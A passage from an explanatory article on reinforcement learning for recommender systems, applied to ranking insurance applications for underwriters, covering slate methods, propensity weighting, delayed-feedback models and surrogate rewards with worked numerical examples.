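Q(s, L) = Σ P(i | s, L) · Q(s, i)

Q(s, L) is the long-term value of showing list L in situation s. P(i | s, L) is the chance that the person chooses item i from that list, and Q(s, i) is the long-term value if they do. The sum covers every item on the list and the possibility of choosing nothing. The system now has to learn one value per item, plus a model of how people choose, which most recommenders already have in some form.

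The formula is exact under two assumptions. The person chooses at most one item from each list, and both the reward and what happens next depend only on that item. An underwriter who opens four files breaks the first assumption. YouTube handles repeated choices by treating each return to the list as a new event, and an insurer could do the same. The second assumption fails when an underwriter passes over an unfamiliar application, keeps thinking about it and opens it the next day. This probably happens, but too rarely to make the formula useless.

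Choosing the items with the highest individual scores doesn't always produce the best list. In one of Ie and colleagues' examples, one item has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.8, and two others each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1. Choosing nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. The probability of each choice is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all the choices. If the system ranks items by appeal times value, the first item ranks highest, and a list of that item and one other has an expected value of (1.6 + 1)/4 = 0.65. A list of the two less appealing items has an expected value of 2/3, or about 0.67, because the more popular item no longer draws clicks away from them. The difference is small here, but Ie and colleagues show that this ranking method can do arbitrarily badly in extreme cases.

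In a simulation with 20 topics and lists of three, SlateQ scored 170.7, compared with 164.2 for a method that learned a separate value for each of 1,140 possible lists and 160.6 for random lists. The per-list method also took about six times as long to train. SlateQ still outperformed short-term ranking when the simulated users chose differently from the way it assumed. In a three-week live test on YouTube, it produced significantly more engagement than the existing system, which optimized only for immediate engagement. These users were choosing videos for themselves, and no comparable test with underwriters or salespeople has appeared.

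Policy gradients also need an adjustment for lists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation by Chen, Beutel and colleagues in which one item has a reward of 10, another 9 and the rest 1. The standard method puts nearly all the probability on the best item, which is right for a list of one. When adjusted for lists of two, it splits the probability roughly 60 to 40 between the two best items.

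### When a bandit is enough

SlateQ learns its item values with an update that looks one list ahead:

new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · (r + γ · value of the next list)

Here α is the learning rate, which is unrelated to the α in LinUCB. γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the old estimate for an application is 4, opening it gives a reward of 1, the next list has a value of 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (1 + 4.5) = 4.15. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the method becomes a bandit.

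A bandit is enough when today's choice barely changes tomorrow's situation, as with one underwriter's morning list. It can also handle a slowly changing portfolio if the description of the situation includes the portfolio, so that coastal buildings score lower once the insurer has covered many of them. But the scores drop only after that coverage has built up. They don't account for the benefit of passing over an acceptable building in May to leave room for a better one in July.

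Full reinforcement learning is worth the trouble when early choices have large later effects. For example, a broker who gets three quick quotes on small contractors may start sending bigger accounts, and a bandit would not credit those quotes for the bigger accounts. But many other things also influence what the broker sends, so the later reward is a noisy measure of the early choice. With so few quotes per underwriter, a bandit seems the sensible place to start.

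The same difficulty exists on consumer platforms with far more data. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a music recommender to maximise the reward over a whole listening session. Each track earned 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 points depending on the share of it the person heard. They estimated that the recommender would earn a higher session reward than models that predict the next track, but they based this estimate on recorded data and a model of listeners, not a live test.

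### Recommenders built on language models

Large shopping and video platforms are adapting language models to recommend products and videos. Each item gets a short code, and the model predicts the code of the item the user will choose next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), developers usually train the model first to reproduce the choices in past records, then improve it with reinforcement learning, most often a policy gradient method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation).

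In one version of GRPO, the model proposes 16 items for a user. If the item the user actually chose next is among them, that item earns 1 and the other 15 earn small penalties. Otherwise, all 16 earn 0. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's spread. This makes the model more likely to propose the chosen item again and less likely to propose the other 15. If the group doesn't include the chosen item, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from it.

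The penalties can also push a user's next item far down the ranking. On a dataset of office products, GRPO raised the share of users whose next item was in the model's top 10 by 0.44 percentage points, but the share whose next item was in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. The top-500 share also fell on the other four datasets, though by less. Many platforms pass hundreds of candidates to a second model for the final ranking, so an item that drops out of the top 500 may never reach that model.

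Chen, Yang and colleagues trace the loss to the 15 items that GRPO treats as wrong answers. The record contains only one next purchase, so if a user bought paper, GRPO penalizes black ink even though it may have been a plausible suggestion. Because ink is plausible for many users, it is penalized often and drops out of the lists of people who would have bought it. Removing the negative updates eliminated both the loss and the gain at the top. Adding a term that preserved the original order of items outside the group of 16 recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points and kept the gain.

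Underwriters leave records similar to these consumer purchases. An underwriter who opens four files out of ten hasn't rejected the other six and may have run out of time. If the unopened files get a reward of 0, a plain policy gradient would make them less likely to be shown only because it made the four opened files more likely to be shown. GRPO would also penalise the unopened files directly.

Live tests have shown modest gains. *GenRec* (2026) reports tests on the home page of the Chinese retailer JD, where a model trained only on past records raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%. Adding a variant of GRPO brought the increases to 9.5% and 8.7%, so most of the gain came before any reinforcement learning. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested a related method, in which a model learns from several teacher models, on the wholesale marketplace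 1688. The method raised sales value by 3.4% over the existing language-model recommender (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%), and rarely shown items got more exposure and clicks.

Many of these systems take their reward from another model that predicts what users will like, and that model can be wrong. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) lists these imperfect rewards as one reason methods from chatbots are hard to apply to recommendation. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one version scored better on some offline reward measures but did not significantly change the main engagement measures in tests with real users. Its developers then limited updates to cases where the reward model seemed reliable, which made training more robust to that model's errors.

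Reinforcement learning in these systems also doesn't necessarily mean planning ahead. GRPO, as described above, rewards a single next choice, which makes it closer to a bandit algorithm. Matveev and colleagues make a similar point about OneRec, a recommender at the video platform Kuaishou. They say it learns to match its reward model instead of maximising long-term reward.

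## Learning from records of past recommendations

Cursor trains only on fresh responses, but an insurer makes too few decisions to do the same. Like most recommenders, its system has to learn from logs of what an earlier version showed people and what they did next. Their responses depend on the quality of the options, but also on which ones the earlier version showed and where it put them on the screen.

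### Options without an outcome

On the morning with 200 open applications, the log contains outcomes for only ten. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, warn against counting the other 190 as failures. A system that did so would lower class C's score because it was rarely shown, and would then show it even less.

Insurers have some information about unlisted applications, because underwriters also find files in the inbox. Matveev and colleagues had similar data from music listeners' own searches for tracks. They used these searches to describe the listener's situation, but didn't count them as choices by the recommender. An insurer could do the same with files found in the inbox. These files won't make up for the missing data on unlisted applications, though, since underwriters mostly look for business they already like, which probably isn't class C.

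### The effect of position

People click more on options near the top of a list, partly because a good ranking puts the best options there and partly because people look there first. The second effect is called position bias, and ordinary logs don't separate it from the first.

Thumbtack, a website where people hire plumbers, cleaners and other professionals, ran an experiment to separate the two (Demsyn-Jones, 2022, *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*). In half of all searches, it swapped one pair of results, chosen at random from eleven possible pairs: positions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on down to 10 and 11, plus 11 and 19. Because the choice was random, Thumbtack could compare how similar professionals did in both positions.

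Position had a large effect near the top, but it made almost no difference whether a professional was placed 11th or 19th. The effect was also much smaller than Thumbtack had estimated from its ordinary logs. Top-ranked professionals succeeded partly because they were better, and Thumbtack had mistaken some of that success for an effect of position. Its ranking had therefore overcorrected for the disadvantage of being placed lower.

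Once the effect of position is known, a system can divide each option's clicks by the attention its positions would normally get. Suppose people look at position 5 half as often as position 1. An option with 10 clicks from 100 showings in position 1 has an adjusted rate of 10/100, or 0.10. One with 6 clicks from 100 showings in position 5 has an adjusted rate of 6/50, or 0.12, and should rank higher.

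The swaps did Thumbtack little harm. In the half of searches with swaps, the share of visitors who contacted a professional was 0.47% lower, which could have been chance (p = 0.09). A new ranking that used the corrected rates then raised that share by 1.6% and the share of visitors who found a match by 1.7%. The new ranking also included a few other new features, but Demsyn-Jones thinks they mattered less.

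Both position and relevance affect clicks. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) examined recommendations that a library website had shown in random order. Higher positions got more clicks, but placing the most relevant item in a position raised that position's click rate by 29% on average. Underwriters read lists as part of their job and may look further down than library users do, so an insurer would have to measure the effect on its own underwriters.

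### Reweighting the log

An insurer can also use logs to estimate how a new recommendation policy would have done without trying it. Suppose the old policy chose between classes A and C at random, showing A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. These probabilities are called propensities. Over 1,000 showings, A produced 120 wins and C produced 16, matching the win rates in the earlier example. The insurer wants to know what would happen if it reversed the probabilities.

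The log contains too many showings of A and too few of C to represent the new policy. The old policy showed C in a fifth of cases and the new one would show it in four fifths, so each C record has to count four times. Each A record has to count a quarter. In general:

weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

estimate = sum of (weight × reward) / number of showings

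This is inverse propensity weighting, since it divides by the propensity.

| Class | Showings | Wins | Weight | Weighted wins | Value per win | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 120 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| C | 200 | 16 | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| Total | 1,000 | 136 | | 94 | | 286 |

The new policy would bring an estimated 0.094 wins per showing, down from 0.136, but its value per showing would be 0.286, up from 0.184. An insurer would reject the new policy if it counted wins but adopt it if it counted value.

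With two classes and fixed probabilities, the insurer could have got the same answer by multiplying each class's average by its new probability and adding the results. Weighting becomes useful when the probabilities vary from case to case, for example because the old policy showed class C mostly to experienced underwriters. The insurer then needs only the probability that applied each time it showed a class. It has to save that probability at the time, because retraining changes the scores that produced it.

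### Zero and near-zero propensities

Suppose the old policy had always shown class A. The log would contain 1,000 showings of A, with 150 wins each weighted by 0.2, and no showings of C. The formula would give a value of 30/1,000, or 0.03, instead of the true 0.286, because it implicitly assigns every showing of class C a value of zero.

Inverse propensity weighting therefore works only if the old policy had some chance of showing everything the new policy might show. A system that always lists its ten highest-scoring applications breaks this condition, because each application has a propensity of either 1 or 0. Weighting cannot recover the outcomes of applications that were never shown. An average weight far from 1 is one warning sign. The average is exactly 1 in the table, but only 0.2 when the old policy never showed class C.

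Small propensities also make the estimate vary widely by chance. If the old policy had shown class C 1% of the time, about 10 of 1,000 showings would be of class C, each with a weight of 80. Each class C win would add 0.32 to the estimated value per showing, so the estimate would be 0.03 with no wins, 0.35 with one, and 0.67 with two. The method is right on average, but ten showings of class C produce no win 43% of the time.

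Even in the original example, the estimate is fairly noisy. Of the 286 units of weighted value, 256 come from 16 wins, and the 95% confidence interval for the value per showing runs from about 0.16 to 0.41. Testing the new policy directly would give the same precision after about 240 showings.

### Reducing the noise

A self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of showings. This helps when the old policy happens to show one class more often than its propensity implies. Suppose it had by chance shown class C 225 times, with 18 wins, and class A 775 times, with 116 wins. The plain estimate of value would be 0.317. Dividing by the average weight, 1.09, gives 0.290, much closer to the true 0.286. But self-normalising can't fix a propensity of zero. If the old policy had never shown class C, the result would be 0.15, which is class A's value.

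Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, recommend a different correction. It subtracts a constant b from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

estimate = b + average of weight × (reward − b)

They prove that, with enough data, the best choice of b gives an error no larger than that of self-normalising, but they consider self-normalising a convenient default for very small samples. In the A and C example, either method would reduce the standard error by only about 3%, because most of the noise comes from the small number of class C wins.

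A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

estimate = predicted value of the new policy + average of weight × (actual reward − predicted reward)

Suppose the model correctly predicts a value of 0.15 per showing for class A but underestimates class C at 0.20. Its prediction for the new policy is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.19. In the log, the 200 showings of class C brought in 64 units, 24 more than the model predicted. With a weight of 4, this adds 96/1,000 = 0.096 and raises the estimate to 0.286.

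The method is called doubly robust because it needs either an accurate model or accurate propensities, but not both. If the records contained no showings of class C, there would be no data to correct the model's prediction, and the estimate would depend entirely on that prediction.

### YouTube's correction

Training a policy on old logs raises the same problem as evaluating one. Chen, Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. The old policy favours the worst items, showing the item with reward 1 ten times as often as the item with reward 10. A policy trained on this log with a plain policy gradient ends up showing each item in proportion to its reward times its old probability. The best item gets under 5% of showings, and the average reward is 5.5, compared with 4 under the old policy and a possible 10. With propensity weights, the policy learns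 to choose the best item every time.

YouTube's recommender shows several videos at once, so its developers added a second factor to the policy gradient:

θ ← θ + η · [π(a | s) / β(a | s)] · K(1 − π(a | s))^(K−1) · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

β(a | s) is the probability that the older systems would show video a in situation s, so the first fraction is the propensity weight. R is the reward including later rewards from the same user. K is the number of draws the policy makes to fill the list, which was 16 in the main test.

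The factor containing K depends on how likely the video already is to make the list. A video with a 1% chance on each draw has a 15% chance of appearing somewhere in 16 draws, and the factor multiplies its update by about 14. At 20% per draw, the video has a 97% chance of appearing, and the factor is about 0.6. Training therefore raises videos that are already likely to appear much less, which leaves room for others. Like SlateQ, the formula assumes that the user chooses at most one video per list and that its value doesn't depend on the other videos.

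The developers couldn't record the true propensities because they didn't control all of the several recommenders that supplied videos, and some recommenders always chose their top-scoring videos. So they trained part of the network to estimate the propensities, β, from past choices. They argue that a system that picks one video now and another later is in effect choosing at random over time. An insurer's scores also change from week to week, so the insurer could make the same argument, but only for applications that sometimes made the list.

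To limit noise, YouTube capped the propensity weight at e³, or about 20. Raising the cap to e⁵, or about 148, reduced watch time by 0.52%. The developers think this may be because the policy learned too much from a few lucky records.

In live tests, propensity weighting nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but total watch time did not change significantly. Adding the factor for lists then raised watch time by 0.85%, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16%. These gains are small, but the system was already highly developed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the tests don't show whether planning for later rewards contributed anything, and that the formula corrects for which video the old systems chose in a given situation but not for how often the new policy would lead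 users into that situation.

### What has followed it

Matveev and colleagues extended the correction to later choices in the same session. If a reward depends on three recommendations in a row, the full correction multiplies three propensity weights. Three weights of 4 multiply to 64, so the noise grows quickly with the length of the session. They limited how many weights to multiply and found that using several gave a higher estimated reward than YouTube's single weight.

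Other developers no longer rely only on old logs. At Kuaishou, the current model generates new suggestions and a second model scores them. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) found that this worked better than using suggestions from an older copy of the model. *OneMall* (2026), which describes Kuaishou's shopping recommender, uses the platform's ranking model to provide the scores. This gives every suggestion a reward, including ones that no user has seen. But if the scoring model learned from past recommendations, its scores for options that the platform rarely showed are based on little evidence, so missing outcomes are still a problem, though harder to notice.

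Some newer systems again use real user responses. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on videos that users watched for a relatively long time and on videos they explicitly disliked. Training only on logs from Kuaishou's older recommender increased watch time but reduced the number of videos viewed. *OxygenREC* (2025), a shopping recommender, uses real responses to decide which generated suggestions count as good or bad, partly to stop the system from exploiting mistakes in its reward model.

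Many of these methods still use a ratio of new to old probabilities, which can make training unstable. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* explains that the usual limits on this ratio can stop the model from learning anything from some records. For suggestions with negative rewards, the ratio may have no effective limit, so a few bad suggestions can dominate training. The paper proposes limiting both positive and negative updates and adjusting their size to the current model's confidence.

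### A few hundred decisions a month

Large platforms can average out much of this noise. Suppose a team of underwriters records 300 decisions a month, while a video platform records a billion. In the A and C example, the new policy's estimated gain over the old one is 0.286 − 0.184 = 0.102 units of value per showing, with a 95% margin of error of about 3/√n, where n is the number of showings.

| Recorded showings | Margin of error on the gain of 0.102 |
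|---|---|
| 300 (one month) | ±0.17 |
| 900 (three months) | ±0.10 |
| 3,600 (one year) | ±0.05 |
| 1 billion | ±0.0001 |

After a month, the insurer can't tell whether the new policy is better or worse. After three months the margin of error is about as large as the gain, and after a year the answer is reasonably clear. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of showings, so the platform's margin is about 1,800 times smaller than the insurer's, even though it has over three million times as much data.

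These figures are optimistic for the insurer because they assume known propensities, only two classes and fixed win rates, and treat the value of a class C win as certain. The 300 decisions would include only about five class C wins, too few for the formula to be very accurate. The new policy would also raise the value per showing by about 55%, an unusually large difference to look for. With the example's figures, a direct test would need over 4 million showings, or more than a thousand years at 300 a month, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.85%, the size of YouTube's gain in watch time.

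Some simple methods also become impractical when there are many options. Yan's *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search* (2021) describes how Yahoo tested new policies on logs from visitors who had seen randomly chosen articles, keeping only the records where the new policy would have picked the same article. If an insurer showed one random application out of 200 at a time, a month of 300 decisions would leave one or two usable records.

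Clicks are more common than wins, so they give a clearer result sooner. In the example, a month of data would show that the new policy gets 0.18 fewer clicks per showing, with a margin of error of about 0.08. An insurer that relied on clicks would then confidently reject the new policy, even though it is more valuable.

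## Results that arrive late

Wins are rarer than clicks and arrive later. A system that retrains every night has to label the quotes that are still open, and the simplest option is to label them as losses.

### Counting open quotes as losses

Suppose the insurer looks at each showing after 30 days and records a loss if there is no win yet. Class A wins take 15 days on average. Class C wins take 60, because brokers and customers need longer with an unfamiliar product. Suppose also that the delays are exponential, which means that a win still to come is as likely to arrive tomorrow however long the insurer has already waited. The share of wins that have arrived after t days is then:

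share arrived = 1 − exp(−t / average delay)

| Class | True win rate | Wins arrived by day 30 | Recorded win rate | True value per showing | Recorded value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 86% | 13.0% | 0.15 | 0.130 |
| C | 8% | 39% | 3.1% | 0.32 | 0.126 |

Class A actually wins 1.9 times as often as class C, but the records show it winning 4.1 times as often. Because of this error, class C appears to be worth slightly less per showing than class A, when it is actually worth more than twice as much.

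Training on every showing from the past 30 days, including yesterday's, makes the error worse. The recorded win rates would be 8.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of 5. Waiting longer reduces the error, but the insurer would need 180 days to see 95% of class C's wins, compared with 45 days for class A. By then a competitor may have changed its prices. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* explains the same trade-off between accurate and fresh data in online advertising. Some advertisers wait a long time for sales, while others immediately count each click as a failure and add a success if a sale follows.

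Advertisers' delays are usually much shorter. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) analyses data from the advertising company Criteo in which most sales came within a day of the first ad and the rest were spread over 12 days. But brokers often tell insurers when a quote has lost, so an insurer can avoid part of the problem by recording "won", "lost" and "open" separately.

### Modelling the delay

If the insurer knows the delay, it can correct the recorded win rate by dividing it by the share of wins that have already been recorded. For Class C, 3.1% divided by 39% gives the true rate of 8%. In practice, the insurer has to estimate both the win rate and the delay from the same records. Olivier Chapelle proposed a way to do this in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), for ads whose sales could come up to a month later.

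Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the model's mathematics. Each click has a probability p of ever leading to a sale. If there is a sale, its delay is exponential with rate λ (lambda), which is 1 divided by the average delay. Both p and λ can depend on the user and the ad. The likelihood of each record is:

- for a sale after d days: p · λ · exp(−λd)
- for no sale after a days: 1 − p + p · exp(−λa)

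The second line adds the probability that there will never be a sale to the probability that there will be one but it takes longer than *a* days. Training fits p and λ to make all the records together as likely as possible.

In the insurer's example, a click on a class C application has a 40% chance of leading to a win. If there is still no result after 30 days, that chance falls to 29%. For class A it is only 5%, because most of its wins would have arrived by then. The model therefore counts a class C file still open at 30 days as 0.29 of a win and a class A file as 0.05, while the simple method counts both as 0.

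The model can confuse slow wins with rare ones. A hundred showings of class C a month ago would have produced roughly three wins by now. That fits both a win rate of 8% with an average delay of 60 days and a win rate of 3.3% with an average delay of 10 days. Only the dates of the three wins can distinguish these cases, and three dates are not much evidence. An insurer would probably do better to start from the delays in similar lines of business.

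Safari and colleagues list several assumptions behind the model, including that the probability of a sale doesn't change over time and that nobody reverses a sale. Insurance customers sometimes cancel, which violates the second of these. The model is also slow to fit, so they propose fitting an ordinary model that counts open cases as failures and then correcting its bias. For a single class of business, the correction is the division described above.

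Real delays are often not exponential. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) presents a model that learns the shape of the delays from the data. It predicted sales better than the exponential model on a real dataset. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and change over time.

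Other versions try to keep the system up to date while results are still arriving. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) trains separate models for early and late sales, so the first-day model can be updated without waiting for sales that come weeks later. *TWICE* (2026) trains its sales model after a short observation period and uses later sales only to update its estimate of the delay. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) corrects results for delay before using them in Thompson sampling. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) extends the approach from predicting whether a sale happens to predicting how much it is worth, which is closer to what an insurer needs.

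### Predicting late results from early ones

A delay model like Chapelle's uses the time that has passed but ignores what has happened in the meantime. A broker who asks for a revised quote on day five is probably more likely to buy than one who has gone quiet. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang use the term surrogate index for a prediction that combines several early signals of this kind:

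index = average late outcome in past cases with the same early signals

Suppose brokers eventually accepted 50% of the past quotes for which they had requested a revision in the first week, and 10% of the others. After a week, the system could then give each new quote a reward of 0.5 if the broker had requested a revision and 0.1 if not, without waiting for the result.

This requires two assumptions. The first is that the choice of what to show affects the late outcome only through the early signals. For example, among quotes that brokers asked to revise, class A and class C would have to win equally often. They may not, because a broker might ask about a class C quote only to find out what the product covers. The second is that early signals still predict late outcomes as they did in past cases.

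A predictor trained mainly on class A is especially likely to misjudge class C. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, found a similar problem in advertising at Kuaishou. The relationship between first-day signals and results after seven days differed substantially between groups of users, so a predictor trained on all users together mostly reflected the largest groups.

Spotify's method for recommending new podcasts treats early signals as imperfect clues instead of replacements for the late outcome. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, wanted to recommend shows that listeners would keep coming back to. Their reward was the number of days a listener returned to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it, which takes about two months to observe. Their model begins with the averages and correlations found in older shows, then updates its estimate for a new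 show every day. In simplified form:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (listening so far − expected listening so far)

The weight is large if early listening predicted total listening well in the older shows, and small if there are too few listeners to average out the noise. Thompson sampling then chooses the shows, as it chose the insurer's classes. With enough listeners, the first eight days of listening explained half of the variation between shows, and the first month explained 95%.

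McDonald and colleagues tested the Spotify method in a 180-day simulation with real listening records from 200 shows. They compared it with a bandit that waited for the full 60-day result and one that used only whether listeners returned the next day. The next-day bandit did about as well as the Spotify method for the first month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that weren't the best. The waiting bandit did badly until the first full results came in. The Spotify method came closest to the performance of a hypothetical bandit that received all 60 days of listening data immediately.

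In *Impatient Bandits*, a longer version of the study, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) found that the method depends on good historical data. When they replaced the correlations from older shows with an uninformative starting point, it did only about as well as waiting for the full result. This could be a problem for insurers, who may have only a handful of lines of business to learn from, while Spotify had 200 older shows with thousands of listeners each.

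Spotify then ran a two-month live test on hundreds of millions of users. Both versions of the system ranked shows by the same score:

score = chance of a first listen if shown × expected days of listening in the next 60

This has the same form as the insurer's value per showing. The existing version could estimate the second factor only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, so it gave newer shows a standard value. The new version also used the incomplete listening records of people who had discovered a show more recently.

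For recently released shows, the new version raised first listens per showing by nearly 30% and days of listening per showing by over 50%. It showed recent releases about as often as before, but chose better ones and matched them to listeners better. Across all shows, days of listening per showing rose by 7% while first listens fell slightly, so the new version would have looked slightly worse if judged by clicks.

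The version in the live test ranked shows by its best estimate, without deliberate exploration. The result is therefore strong evidence for predicting late outcomes from early ones, but the evidence for combining this with Thompson sampling still comes from simulations.

### Training on a fast signal and checking it

An insurer could also train on clicks alone and check that more clicks bring more value. It might first compare showings with a click to those without. Those with a click will always look better, because an application that nobody opens can't become a sale. If the insurer showed classes A, B and C equally often, the correlation between clicks and value across showings would be +0.36.

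But class A gets the most clicks and is worth 0.15 per showing, while a class chosen at random would be worth 0.18 on average. This is a surrogate paradox, in which the proxy rises with the true outcome from case to case, yet choosing the option with the highest proxy makes the outcome worse.

Thumbtack has studied this problem in choosing which push notifications to send its users. The result it cares about is a conversion within 30 days, which comes too late to train on. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, propose five checks before a company trusts a proxy reward:

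1. **Alignment.** Rank the options by their average proxy and by their average true outcome. If the two rankings clearly run in opposite directions, reject the proxy.
2. **Need for personalisation.** Compare a contextual bandit with a bandit that ignores the user and with sending everyone the same message.
3. **Learnability.** Find out how often the proxy gives any signal, and replay old records step by step to see how fast a bandit would learn from it.
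4. **Honest intervals.** Check that the margins of error reflect how little of the data applies to the new policy.
5. **Delay.** Add up the wait for the proxy, the time needed to collect enough data and the wait for the true outcome.

To test the first check, Lee and colleagues simulated options with true success rates from 10% to 30%. The proxy was the true outcome plus noise and a bonus that was largest for the worst options. The correlation between proxy and outcome was +0.77 across individual users but −1.0 across options. The policy that maximised the proxy always chose the worst option, so it did 50% worse than random choice and 67% worse than the best option. Lee and colleagues designed the example to fail in this way, so it shows that the paradox is possible but not how common it is.

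They also produced the paradox by accident-prone but ordinary means, using public data on forest types. The task was to choose the right type out of seven, and the proxy was a model's confidence in each. A common adjustment makes such models pay more attention to rare types. As they strengthened it, the policy that followed the proxy got worse:

| Strength of adjustment | Accuracy compared with always choosing the best single type | Correlation across options |
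|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50% | +1.0 |
| 2 | −27% | +0.21 |
| 4 | −83% | −0.82 |

At strength 2, the correlation across individual cases was still +0.32. The correlation across options was a better warning, but it was also still positive when the policy was already doing harm. An insurer should therefore stop if this check is negative and proceed only to a live test if it is positive, as Lee and colleagues also recommend.

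The third check favours signals that arrive often. In another simulation, two rewards had the same best options, but one was visible every time and the other only 10% of the time. The two scored equally in an estimate from the complete records. But when a bandit learned step by step, it was up to 50 percentage points ahead in the early stages with the frequent reward. This is a good reason to use clicks, provided they pass the first check.

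Personalisation can also look more useful than it is. When Lee and colleagues simulated users whose characteristics had no effect on the outcome, a contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6%. All of that gain came from finding messages that were better for everyone.

If Thumbtack sent one of five messages at random, only about a fifth of the old records would match a new policy's choices. Some methods fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, which can make the results look far more certain than they are. Lee and colleagues showed this with about 10,000 records from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, where the true click rate of the policy they were evaluating was 0.420%. A prediction model gave a narrow 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which excluded the true rate. Methods based on propensity weighting gave intervals that contained the true rate but were about 0.8 percentage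 points wide, nearly twice the rate itself.

The evidence from Thumbtack's own notifications is weaker. The company had been training on a same-day signal that rose with conversions across users. Across its five messages, however, the correlation was about −0.8, so messages that scored higher on the signal tended to convert less. The correlation became positive when the signal was measured over a longer period. With only five messages, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur about 7% of the time even if the two rankings were unrelated. Lee and colleagues call the case an anecdote, and none of the rewards they considered did significantly better than the existing policy.

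Thumbtack later ran a live test with a reward chosen by the five checks. The one-day signal would again have promoted messages that did poorly over 25 days, but the new reward did not improve the overall business result. Lee and colleagues think this is because the messages were too similar for most users. In the one group of users where the messages clearly differed, the policy beat random assignment by 43%, though the researchers describe this result as exploratory. They did not run the most informative test, which would randomly assign some users to a bandit trained on the old reward and others to one trained on the new reward.

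### Using a few true outcomes

A proxy doesn't have to rank options correctly to be useful if the insurer also has some true outcomes. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, use predictions to correct for luck in a small sample:

estimate = average true result − λ × (average prediction for these cases − average prediction for past cases)

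Here λ depends mainly on how closely the predictions follow the true results. Suppose an insurer has 20 finished class C cases with 3 wins, or 15%. Its model gave these cases an average win chance of 12%, and 8% for class C applications in general, which suggests that the 20 cases were unusually promising. If λ is 1, the estimate falls by the full 4-point difference, from 15% to 11%. If the model's predictions were all 5 percentage points too high, the estimate would be the same, because only the difference between the two averages matters.

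Ji and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, this method reduces the reward lost while learning, even when the predictions rank the options in the wrong order. Choosing options by the predictions alone works only if they rank the options correctly.

True outcomes sometimes cost money to obtain. For example, an insurer could pay an actuary to estimate the likely claims on a new policy. That estimate is a much better guide to the true outcome than the fact of a sale, but the insurer can't afford one for every policy. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study which outcomes a system should pay for when the proxy is available first.

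Their method considers how much an outcome would help to choose between the policies under consideration, and how uncertain the outcome remains once the proxy is known. If every policy would have shown the same application, its outcome doesn't help to choose between them. In a comparison of two policies, the best probability of obtaining an outcome is proportional to the product of these two quantities. For example, if two kinds of case matter equally to the comparison, but the typical prediction error is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the system should obtain outcomes for the first kind five times as often.

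Paying more often for uncertain cases would bias the results, so the method corrects for it in much the same way as a doubly robust estimate:

reward = prediction + (true outcome − prediction) / chance of paying

If the system doesn't pay, it uses the prediction alone. Suppose the prediction is 0.3, the true outcome is 1 and the chance of paying is 0.25. The reward is 3.1 a quarter of the time and 0.3 otherwise, which averages to the true outcome of 1.

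Seeing the proxy before deciding whether to obtain the true outcome can greatly reduce a learner's losses. Lee and Kosorok construct a case with two actions in which the true outcome reveals the better action only when the proxy has a certain value. The proxy gives no information about which action is better, but it does identify which outcomes are worth obtaining. With 10,000 decisions and a limit of 100 true outcomes, a learner that must choose which to obtain before seeing the proxy has an expected loss of at least 12.5 units of reward in the worst case. A learner that sees the proxy first can keep its expected loss to half a unit.

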